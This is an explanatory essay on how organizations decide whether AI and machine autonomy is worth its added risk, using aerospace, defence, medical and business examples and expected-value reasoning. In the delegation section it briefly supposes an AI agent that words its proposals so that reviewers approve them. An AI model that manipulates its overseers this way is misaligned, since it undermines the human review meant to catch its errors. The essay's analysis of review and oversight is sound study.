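# How organizations decide whether the benefit of autonomy justifies the added risk

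## What an organization decides when it grants autonomy

Autonomy is a machine's authority to act without a human approving each action first. Space agencies give it to probes, armed forces to air-defence systems, hospitals to diagnostic software, and companies to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run code, send messages and operate other software. These organizations hope to gain speed, reach or savings, but they risk failures that a human check might have stopped. Aerospace and defence engineers have long had written procedures for weighing these gains against the risks, while the companies that build and use AI agents are still developing theirs.

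### Authority and capability

*Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021) quotes NASA's definition of autonomy as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external ...". The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, instead described autonomy as the "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries" (quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study*, 2016). Delegation is the more useful idea for a decision about risk, because an organization can grant or withdraw authority by changing a setting, whereas developing an ability may take years of engineering.

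The Board also distinguished autonomy from automation, in which a system follows fixed rules that allow no deviation. The probes Galileo and Cassini ran for up to 14 days between contacts with Earth, according to Nesnas and colleagues, but they had relatively little autonomy because they were mostly executing commands that people on the ground had written in advance. The exception was the on-board software that recognized faults and began a recovery without prior approval from Earth.

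The same program can operate with more or less authority. Software that screens photographs of the retina can advise a doctor, draft a referral for the doctor to approve, or send the referral without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, argues more generally that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

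In February 2026, users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. On most individual and team plans, the default is now an automated check that tries to block irreversible or destructive actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Users may well grant less authority than the software could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The 99.9th percentile of these stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had caused it, each release should have produced a jump, so Anthropic inferred that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them.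 The inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because the length of a stretch also depends on the task and the model's speed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

Capability still matters, since it governs how often the machine errs. It does not settle what an error would cost, or who would pay.

### Four functions, each with its own setting

The widely cited paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A missile battery might collect and classify radar signals with no human help, recommend a single target, and leave the firing to an officer.

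The model's ten-level scale for the function of choosing goes back to Sheridan's earlier work. Frost, Goebel and Celaya restate it in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

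Authority to act without prior approval begins at level 6 of the ten-level scale. If the officer is absent, distracted or slow, a battery at level 5 holds its fire, but a battery at level 6 shoots.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on the mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill of the people who work with the machine. Reliability and the consequences of decisions came second. They put people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who has approved a long run of correct recommendations may stop examining new ones, and approval at level 5 would then protect less than it appears to.

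Frost and colleagues report that the model's creators conceded it has no rule for picking a level and no weights for the criteria. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may describe operators in complex systems poorly, so their predictions may not match what happens in practice. It is therefore safer to use the four functions and ten levels to state exactly what authority an organization is handing over, and to look elsewhere for evidence on how well the arrangement will work. Writers on AI agents have since drawn up their own scales.

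### Hazards, severity and acceptance in four cases

The vocabulary of risk comes mostly from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, and risk as the combination of the accident's severity and probability.

NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe relied on autonomy for the last stage of its descent to collect a sample from an asteroid, because it was too far from Earth for anyone to steer it by hand. In such a descent, a boulder near the landing point is a hazard. The severity is the loss of the spacecraft, and the probability depends on how many boulders there are and how well the software recognizes them. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) adds the scenario, the chain of events that leads from the source of the risk to the harm. Writing out the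 chain helps engineers find places to break it. For instance, they might program the probe to back away if its camera detects a boulder below.

In a clinic without an eye specialist, screening software may classify a diseased retina as healthy, and the patient may be sent home. The clinic can add safeguards, such as rejecting blurred photographs and calling patients back every year, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. Some of that risk is not new, because some of these patients would never have seen a specialist and their disease would have gone unnoticed anyway. The baseline is what would happen without the autonomy, and the added risk is the expected harm with autonomy minus the expected harm under the baseline. The added risk is positive for a patient who would have travelled to a specialist but now stays home with false reassurance, though it may even be negative for patients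 who would otherwise have had no examination.

A missile battery that has seconds to respond could mistake a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. The Department of Defense rates hazards like this by sorting severity into four categories and probability into six levels, then using a table to convert each pair into a rating of High, Serious, Medium or Low. An accident that could kill someone is Catastrophic, the worst severity category. If its probability is Remote, which means unlikely but possible during the life of the equipment, the rating is Serious. Engineers can lower the rating to Medium by making the accident Improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. They can lower it further only by eliminating the hazard, and training and warnings don't count as elimination.

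Someone must then decide whether to switch the battery on. Risk acceptance is a formal decision by a named person or body to proceed despite a stated residual risk. The decision authority is whoever is entitled to make that decision. The Department requires this acceptance before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

Giving a software agent access to a company's systems raises the question of whether any damage it does can be undone. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives the examples of an agent accidentally deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. How bad a deletion is depends largely on whether the company kept a backup. The military standard similarly classifies significant environmental damage as Catastrophic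 if it is irreversible and as Critical, one category lower, if it is reversible.

Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, each in isolation. At the average rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would still take 40 that nobody can undo.

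### Benefits that only autonomy can give

Some benefits are enabling, which means only autonomy can deliver them because no human could respond in time. Others are labour-saving, where a human could do or check the work and the machine only makes it cheaper.

Nesnas and colleagues offer a strict test for spacecraft. A spacecraft requires autonomy when it or its surroundings change, nobody can predict the change, and it has to respond before its next contact with Earth. If any of these conditions fails, people on the ground can do the job. During the approach to a small asteroid, for example, controllers have time to refine their estimates of its shape and motion, and they usually make the decisions themselves. A rover that starts to slip on a steep slope meets all three conditions. The missile battery also meets them if the time limit is an operator's reaction time instead of the next contact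 with Earth.

Nesnas and colleagues write that space missions adopt autonomy only when they cannot meet their objectives without it, and that agencies often reject autonomy that would only raise productivity because they think it adds risk. They argue for more autonomy, but they find this caution understandable because missions are expensive and rare.

Military benefits need sorting in the same way. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) listed fewer soldiers in danger, faster and better decisions when time is short, and missions that would otherwise be impossible. Faster decisions may depend on autonomy, but keeping soldiers out of danger often doesn't, because remote control does that too. C4ISRNET reported that many of the Pentagon's systems at the time were remotely operated. Autonomy adds protection only where the radio link is too slow or unreliable for an operator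 to control the system from a safe distance.

Whether a benefit is enabling also depends on how ambitious the organization is. A lunar rover would not normally need autonomy, because the Moon is close enough to Earth. But Intrepid, a proposed lunar mission, would have to drive 1,800 kilometres in four years and place its instruments hundreds of times, and a detailed study concluded that limits on communication would force it to operate largely on its own. A shorter route might not require this. Mission planners often trim their scientific goals to avoid needing autonomy. When someone defends autonomy as indispensable, it therefore makes sense to ask whether the goal that requires it justifies the risk.

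The clinic is a mixed case. It has no specialist on site, but one elsewhere could read the photographs and reply the next day. Autonomy enables the clinic to give results to patients who would not come back for them, and for the rest it saves a specialist's time.

When the only benefit of autonomy is saved labour, an organization has to compare it with other ways of saving the same labour. Suppose a company wants to let its software agent act alone because employees are tired of approving every step. Prior review is a weak safeguard when people must do it constantly, and Willison doubts that clicking "OK" every few steps makes anyone safer. But the company could require approval for irreversible actions only. At Anthropic's average rate of irreversible actions, employees would then review 8 of every 1,000 actions and let the other 992 through. Full autonomy would save only the labour of reviewing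 those eight, so the company would have to decide whether that saving justifies giving up the human check on irreversible actions.

This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of selective review. The company needs a way to identify the right eight actions, the agent may have to wait for an employee to respond, and reversible mistakes also cost money. Still, the company has other inexpensive options, such as regular backups, narrower permissions, or a copy of the database for the agent to practise on. If it compares full autonomy only with approval of every step, it will credit autonomy with savings that these measures could have delivered at less risk.

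### Four questions behind every grant

When an organization grants autonomy, it decides four things, explicitly or not: what baseline to compare autonomy with, how much benefit autonomy brings, how much risk it adds and to whom, and who may accept that risk. The baseline has to come first because the benefit and the added risk are both measured against it, so a bad choice distorts both. NASA's procedure requires managers to identify alternatives and analyse the risk of each before they select one and accept its risk.

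Autonomy often benefits some people while putting others at risk. An air-defense battery protects the troops around it but endangers the crews of friendly aircraft. A company's agent saves its employees time, but a customer may receive a mistaken email that no one can recall. The Department of Defense partly addresses this problem by requiring a representative of the users, equal in standing to the person who accepts the risk, to agree formally before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. That representative is a command or agency, so people outside the armed forces have at most an indirect voice.

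Under the military standard, a separate instruction lists the authorities who may accept the risk. NASA holds one person accountable for each acceptance and does not allow a committee to fill that role, so there is little doubt after a failure about who chose to proceed.

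## The expected-value calculation for acting without human approval

An organization should compare a risk with the benefit before accepting it. The usual method is to calculate an expected value by listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding up the products. The total is the average result the organization would get if it faced the same decision many times, so the method suits a software agent that takes thousands of similar actions a day better than it suits a space mission that flies once.

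### When to act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked through the calculation for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then either opened the calendar and filled in the details or left the user alone.

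There are four possible outcomes, because the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. Only two differences between these utilities matter. Let g be the gain from taking a wanted action and c the loss from taking an unwanted one, both compared with not acting. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is better when

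p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(c + g).

Suppose a software agent issues refunds. A correct refund saves $2 of an employee's time, and a wrong one costs the company $98. The agent should act alone only if the probability that the refund is correct exceeds 98/(98 + 2), or 98%. At exactly 98%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $1.96. If the company could recover enough of each wrong refund to reduce the loss to $8, the threshold would fall to 80%. A company can therefore justify more autonomy by reducing the cost of mistakes, without making the agent more accurate.

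The threshold is useful only if the probability is accurate. LookOut's probability came from a text classifier that its developers first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the refund agent is right only 95% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, the company loses an average of $3 on each of those refunds.

Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. Suppose asking an employee about a refund costs $1, and the employee always answers correctly. Asking is better than doing nothing when p × $2 is more than $1, which means p is above 50%. Acting alone is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong refund, (1 − p) × $98, is less than $1, which means p is above about 99%. The agent should ask when p is between those two thresholds. If asking cost more than $1.96, it would never be the best option.

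LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does this makes an implicit assumption about the utilities. For example, a company that lets the refund agent act at 90% confidence is behaving as if a wrong refund costs $18. Managers who think it costs more than that should raise the threshold.

### Comparing a human's mistakes with a machine's

If LookOut did nothing, the user could still open the calendar by hand. In many safety jobs, the alternative to a machine is a person who does the same work and also makes mistakes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between the two. It requires the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

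With these inputs, the expected cost of the mistakes in each period is

The expected cost of misses and false alarms is (probability of failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (probability of no failure × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm).

In a hypothetical example, a pump fails in 1 of every 1,000 periods. A missed failure costs $100,000 and a needless shutdown costs $500. A human operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal periods. An automatic system misses only 5% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of normal periods. On average, the operator's mistakes cost about $25 per period and the system's about $30, so the operator is the better choice despite missing four times as many failures. If the pump failed twice as often, the costs would be about $45 for the operator and $35 for the system. The two options cost the same at a failure rate of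 about 1 in 750.

An organization that looks only at miss rates would automate this job too early, because when failures are rare, almost every period is a chance for a false alarm.

Sheridan and Parasuraman assume that the costs and the prior probability of failure are the same whether a human or a machine does the job. That is reasonable for the pump but less so for AI agents. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reach" for the actions and problems open to an agent. A program with access to every customer account can do good that no single employee could, but it can also make larger mistakes. The organization then has to estimate costs and benefits separately for the human and the machine.

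### When prior review is worth its cost

Often the organization can have the machine propose each action and a person check it. In the refund example, this person was always right. Real reviewers miss some harmful actions, so the calculation needs a catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

Without review, the expected loss per action is the error rate times the loss per error. Review removes a share of that loss equal to the catch rate. It therefore pays when

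cost of review per action < error rate × catch rate × loss per error.

Suppose a company's agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 actions, each error costs $5,000, and each review costs $1. The expected loss without review is $5 per action. A reviewer who catches 50% of the errors saves $2.50 per action, so review is worth its cost. A reviewer who catches only 10% saves $0.50, so the company does better to let the agent act without review. If each error costs $500,000, even the reviewer who catches 10% saves $50 per action, which is far more than the $1 review costs.

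The formula only compares review with no review, so a company must still check whether the action is worth taking at all. In the last case, the reviewer catches 10% of errors, which leaves an expected loss of $450 per action. Few actions are worth that much, so the agent may not be safe to use even with review. With the $5,000 loss and the reviewer who catches 50% of errors, errors and review together cost $3.50 per action, compared with $5 without review. An action that brings in $4 is then worth taking with review but not without it.

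The cost of review includes wages, delays, and the earnings lost when a reviewer blocks a correct action by mistake. If the reviewer rejects 2% of correct actions and each would have earned $20, these mistakes cost an average of $0.40 per correct action.

Averages can also be misleading. Suppose an error would cost $50 in 99 of every 100 actions and $495,000 in the remaining one. The average loss per error is still about $5,000, so with a 10% catch rate, full autonomy seems better under the formula. But reviewing a dangerous action saves $49.50 on average, while reviewing an ordinary one saves half a cent, so the company should review only the dangerous ones. It also needs to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, since a reviewer who approves everything catches none.

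### The value of waiting before an irreversible action

Some actions pass all of these tests and are still premature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The owner can delay development but can't undo it. If the owner will later learn more about the land's value, preserving it now has an extra benefit, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

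The same reasoning applies to a software agent that finds an old database and proposes to delete it. Deletion saves the company $1,000 in storage if nobody needs the data, but leaves it $9,000 worse off if somebody does. Horvitz's threshold is therefore 90%, so a well-calibrated agent that is 95% sure nobody needs the data would delete it, for an expected gain of $500.

Now suppose an audit will show in a month whether the company needs the database, and that storing it until then costs $50. There is a 95% chance that the company will then delete the database and save $950, and a 5% chance that it will keep the database at no extra cost. Waiting is therefore worth $902.50 on average, compared with $500 for deleting immediately. The agent should delete the database without waiting only if it is more than 99.4% sure that the company doesn't need it.

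*Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the expected value of the best choice made without them. If the company had to choose next month without the audit, it would do best to delete the database anyway, for an expected $450. The option value is therefore $902.50 minus $450, or $452.50. The paper proves that option value can never be negative. Someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the information, so learning more can't make the choice worse on average. The proof doesn't assume that the decision-maker dislikes risk.

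Waiting has no such value if nothing will be learned, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* emphasizes. Without the audit, a month's delay would just cost $50. Delay can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's example of global warming, money spent on control may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens in the meantime may be irreversible too. A rover that slips on a slope could also be damaged beyond repair while it waits.

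There is little evidence on the size of option value, and it comes from environmental policy. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues, who studied forest conservation in Costa Rica, found option value much less important than ordinary questions about valuing the forest. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed people about water quality at a lake in Iowa and found a large effect, but had only 158 respondents. For software, option value is probably most useful as a reason to look for easy ways to delay an action, such as moving files to a recycle bin for 30 days before erasing them.

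### Discretion for an informed but biased agent

The calculation so far assumes that the machine's mistakes are accidents, but a machine may also be optimizing for a goal slightly different from its owner's. Economists have studied this problem since Holmström's work around 1980, mostly in human employees. In their models, a principal has the authority to decide, while an agent knows more about the situation but has different preferences.

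Suppose a shop can let a program order its stock. The right order varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 50 units, which is a variance of 2,500. Each week, the program orders exactly 30 units more than the right number. Assume the harm grows with the square of the error, so an order off by 20 units is four times as bad as one off by 10.

If the program decides, its squared error is always 30², or 900. If the manager decides without the program's information, the best choice is the average order, and the expected squared error is the variance, 2,500, so the manager should let the program decide. In general, the principal should give an informed agent discretion when the agent's squared bias is smaller than the variance of what the principal doesn't know.

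Autonomy is harder to justify for a program that makes random mistakes as well as biased ones, because the variance of the random mistakes adds to its squared bias. If their standard deviation is 45 units, the program's expected squared error rises to 2,925, and the manager should take over.

The manager might instead ask the program for its estimate and then decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this arrangement with delegation and finds that the principal (here, the manager) does better to delegate, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

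Dessein's result is an argument against prior review only for some machines. An agent with its own aims may slant its advice if it expects the principal to act on that advice differently than the agent would like. The shop's program doesn't do this. It orders 30 units too many whether or not anyone checks, so a manager who knew this could subtract 30. The result is more relevant to an AI agent that has learned to word its proposals so that people approve them.

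The principal can also grant discretion within limits. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who fixes a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent choose among them. It shows that when the two sides' preferences are similar enough, the best set is an interval. The shop could set a maximum order, which would let the program choose freely in ordinary weeks and reduce its over-ordering in the busiest ones. Spending limits on company credit cards work similarly.

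These models usually assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 points on average. She could let Bob decide instead. He sees one value that is not in the box, but he overvalues the contents by 4 points or undervalues them by 3, and Alice doesn't know which.

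An unbiased Bob would earn Alice about 2.33 points on average, so his information is worth having. With the bias he earns her only 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Bob's bias would matter less if his information were better or the stakes were different. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision must regard the agent's values and beliefs as almost perfectly aligned with her own. Delegating one type of decision can make sense with much less alignment, so an organization has better reason to grant authority task by task than to declare an agent trustworthy in general.

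People may also underestimate the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) had people make choices about risk, delayed rewards, sharing money and strategy, then predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, with a bonus paid for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's choice. People with more experience of AI did no better. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. But participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they personally had, and He, Shorrer and Xia expect that habit to persist.

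Such misjudgments can turn an improvement into a loss. Suppose a shop manager always thinks the program's bias is half its true size. If the program orders 120 units too many, the manager believes the excess is 60. Since 60² is more than 2,500, the expected squared error when the manager does the ordering, the manager keeps control. The developer then cuts the excess to 80 units. The manager now believes it is 40 and hands over the ordering, and the expected squared error rises from 2,500 to 6,400. He, Shorrer and Xia also derive, in their own model, that better alignment can hurt users who overestimate it.

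### Where the calculation fails

Most of these formulas require an error rate, and nobody knows the error rate of a new system. A company can instead calculate the rate at which its decision would change. If each error loses $5,000 and a $1 review catches half of errors, review saves money on average whenever the agent errs more than once in 2,500 actions. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side of that rate, the company doesn't need a precise one.

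If some estimates of the error rate justify review and others don't, the company should use their probability-weighted average rather than the likeliest one. Suppose it is 90% sure that the agent errs once in 10,000 actions but thinks there is a 10% chance that it errs once in 100. The average is about 1 in 900, mostly because of the less likely rate, so review is worth about $2.70 per action. Using the likeliest rate alone would put that value at only $0.25.

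The company could also let the agent act and count its mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues compare this to a gambler who learns which slot machine pays best by playing them all. In their preliminary simulations, the principal gradually learned when to delegate, but they warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. For example, a company may be able to afford several $5,000 mistakes while it learns, but not one $500,000 mistake.

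A principal who cannot assign probabilities can choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach. Suppose the shop knows only that the right order is between 0 and 100 units. The best fixed rule is to give the program full discretion if its bias is 50 units or less, and otherwise to order 50 units every week. Random rules do better. With a bias of exactly 50 units, the best fixed rule has a worst-case squared error of 2,500. The shop can reduce this to 1,875 by ordering 25 units with probability one-third and otherwise letting the program choose between 50 and 100. Still, few organizations would want to justify a random grant of authority after an accident.

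Review is worth less than it seems when the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. The catch rate in the formula is the share of this agent's errors that the reviewer stops, which may be much lower than the share of errors the reviewer stops in general. If a customer's file contains the wrong address, the agent will use that address, and a reviewer who checks the agent's work against the file will approve it.

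Adding another reviewer may not help either. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%, and in the $5,000 example the second reviewer is worth $1.25 per action. If they overlook exactly the same errors, the second reviewer is worth nothing. This is a particular concern for companies that use one AI model to check another, since models with similar training may miss the same errors.

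A different problem arises when losses have no clear upper limit. An agent might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $500,000 loss, and so on. Each possibility adds $5 to the expected loss per action, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. There is also the least evidence about the largest losses. The OECD notes that the scale, timing and probability of some climate catastrophes are all unknown. It suggests that waiting may still reveal something about the probabilities but leaves open how far the method can handle such cases.

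An expected-value calculation also assumes that the organization will survive its losses and collect the later gains. A company that goes bankrupt after one error can't make the money back on the next million actions. This is a reason to set a separate limit on the probability of ruin, even when the expected value is high.

Finally, the result depends on whose losses the organization counts. Suppose a correct automated email saves a company $2, while a wrong one costs the company $5 and the customer $500. If the company counts only its own loss, the email must be more than 71% likely to be correct to justify sending it without approval. If it also counts the customer's loss, the threshold is 99.6%. Competition may push the company towards the lower figure. Similarly, in environmental economics, *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private developers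 invest more than is best for society when some of the costs fall on the environment.

A law that made the company compensate its customers would bring the two thresholds together. It would work less well when money can't repair the harm or when victims never find out what caused the harm. Even if the calculation counts every loss, a large saving for many people can outweigh a severe injury to someone who gained nothing and never agreed to the risk, so whether taking that risk is morally right remains an open question.

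## How the benefit is measured and why it is often overstated

The formulas for weighing autonomy against its risks all require an estimate of the benefit. Organizations often get that estimate from a vendor, a short pilot project or their own staff's impressions, and estimates from all three sources tend to be too high.

### Estimating a benefit

If a company's refund agent issues 10,000 refunds a month without approval and saves $2 of an employee's time on each, the obvious estimate of the benefit is $20,000 a month.

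That estimate uses the wrong baseline if the company had a cheaper alternative to checking everything, such as letting the agent issue small refunds and having employees approve only large ones. If that would have saved $14,000, full autonomy adds only $6,000. The company must then subtract the added cost of supervision and repair. If it spends an extra $2,500 a month on checking the agent's logs and $1,500 on dealing with customers whose refunds went wrong, the benefit is $2,000, a tenth of the first estimate. Money refunded to the wrong people is also a cost, but the company should count it only once, as part of the risk.

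The company should decide in advance which outcome would count as success, because managers who choose a measure afterwards will often find one that seems to have improved, even if the agent made no difference. If they look at 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, the chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Organizations also need a control group. For example, an agent might complete refunds in 7 minutes on average, when employees took 10 before it was introduced. If employees now take 8, perhaps because of a better form, the agent saves only 1 minute per refund rather than 3. This comparison is fair only if the organization assigns refunds at random, because employees who can choose will probably give the agent the easy ones.

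Even random assignment can miss effects on other people. An agent that writes confusing emails makes more work for the phone staff, who serve customers in both groups. The company could detect this by assigning whole offices at random, though it would need more data to get an equally precise answer.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The 16 programmers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with then-current versions of Anthropic's Claude.

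Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a reduction of 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The trial included so few programmers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the time saving the programmers reported. An employer who relied on their opinions would have bought the tools and planned for faster work, and would not have discovered the mistake by asking them again after the trial.

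METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, rather than slowing them down as before. It began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for ten programmers from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, because many keen users of AI stayed out of the trial or kept some of their tasks out of it. Models have also improved since then.

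Both trials compared working with AI to working without it. Neither measured autonomy on its own, which would require comparing an agent that needs approval for each action with the same agent acting without approval.

Time saved is also an imperfect measure of benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for tasks that it makes faster but that matter little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If she would never have built it without AI, the benefit is the dashboard's value to her project, which may be much less than the value of nine hours of her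 time.

Even the reported gains in value may be too high. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### A more precise robot and more dislocated hips

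A machine can do its job more precisely without improving the outcome people care about. The surgical robot ROBODOC milled a cavity in the thigh bone to hold the stem of an artificial hip. A surgeon planned the operation using software, and the robot then cut the bone itself. According to the review *Evidence for robots*, the robot was meant to make the implant fit perfectly so that bone would grow into it, fewer implants would fail and fewer patients would have thigh pain.

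In an early experiment on 14 thigh bones from cadavers, the robot reproduced one of the implant's planned angles more accurately than surgeons working by hand. Börner and colleagues reported good initial results in 300 patients. But accuracy is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because they expect it to predict something more important, such as whether patients can walk without pain.

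Honl and colleagues published a randomized trial of 154 patients in 2003. Surgeons operated on 80 by hand and tried to use the robot on the other 74. The system failed in 18% of the robotic operations, and the surgeons had to finish by hand. The robotic operations also took longer. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 11 patients (18%) in the robotic group later dislocated their new hip, compared with 3 (4%) in the manual group. Surgeons had to revise the implants of 9 patients (15%) in the robotic group and 2 (3%) in the manual group.

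The percentages for the robot seem to leave out the patients whose surgeons switched to manual surgery, since 11 dislocations are 18% of about 61 patients, not 74. A hospital deciding whether to use the robot should include those patients, because it will face the same failures. Even if none of them dislocated a hip, the dislocation rate would be 15%, about four times the manual rate. The hospital would also have to keep its surgeons in practice at manual surgery, which reduces any saving.

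One reason precision did not help may be that surgeons don't know exactly which implant position to aim for. *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* accepts that robots may position implants more precisely, but notes that the safe position for each patient remains undefined and that dislocation has many causes.

Some evidence favors ROBODOC. In a study by Nishihara and colleagues, five patients in the manual group had a thigh bone fracture during surgery, significantly more than in the robotic group. *Robotic-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty Compared With Manual Techniques*, a meta-analysis of 16 comparative studies, found fewer complications overall with robots. Robotic operations took about 8 minutes longer, and dislocations and hip function did not differ significantly. A hospital could reasonably buy a robot to reduce complications, but it should not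 assume that better implant positioning will prevent dislocations.

For software that screens photographs of the retina, accuracy on a set of test images is a surrogate for the number of people who keep their sight. That number also depends on whether patients who test positive get treatment.

### Savings that leave out quality and rework

The Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to the company's profit that year.

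Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people again and promised customers that they could always reach a human.

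An assistant can have better early figures than human agents while giving worse service if the two get different questions. In a hypothetical example, 10% of customers with easy questions and 40% of those with hard questions have to contact the company again after talking to the assistant. For human agents, the rates are 5% and 30%. But if 90% of the assistant's questions are easy and 80% of the human agents' questions are hard, the overall rate is 13% for the assistant and 25% for the humans. The assistant looks almost twice as good although it is worse at both kinds of question. Randomly assigning chats would have prevented this by giving both a similar mix of questions.

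Headlines about Klarna's reversal exaggerated it. When the company announced its new recruitment scheme, only two people had started work, according to Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers*. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna seems to have overestimated how well it could manage without people, but still found the assistant worth expanding.

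Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank conceded that workloads had risen, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank told Information Age that its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant. It apologized and let the workers keep their jobs.

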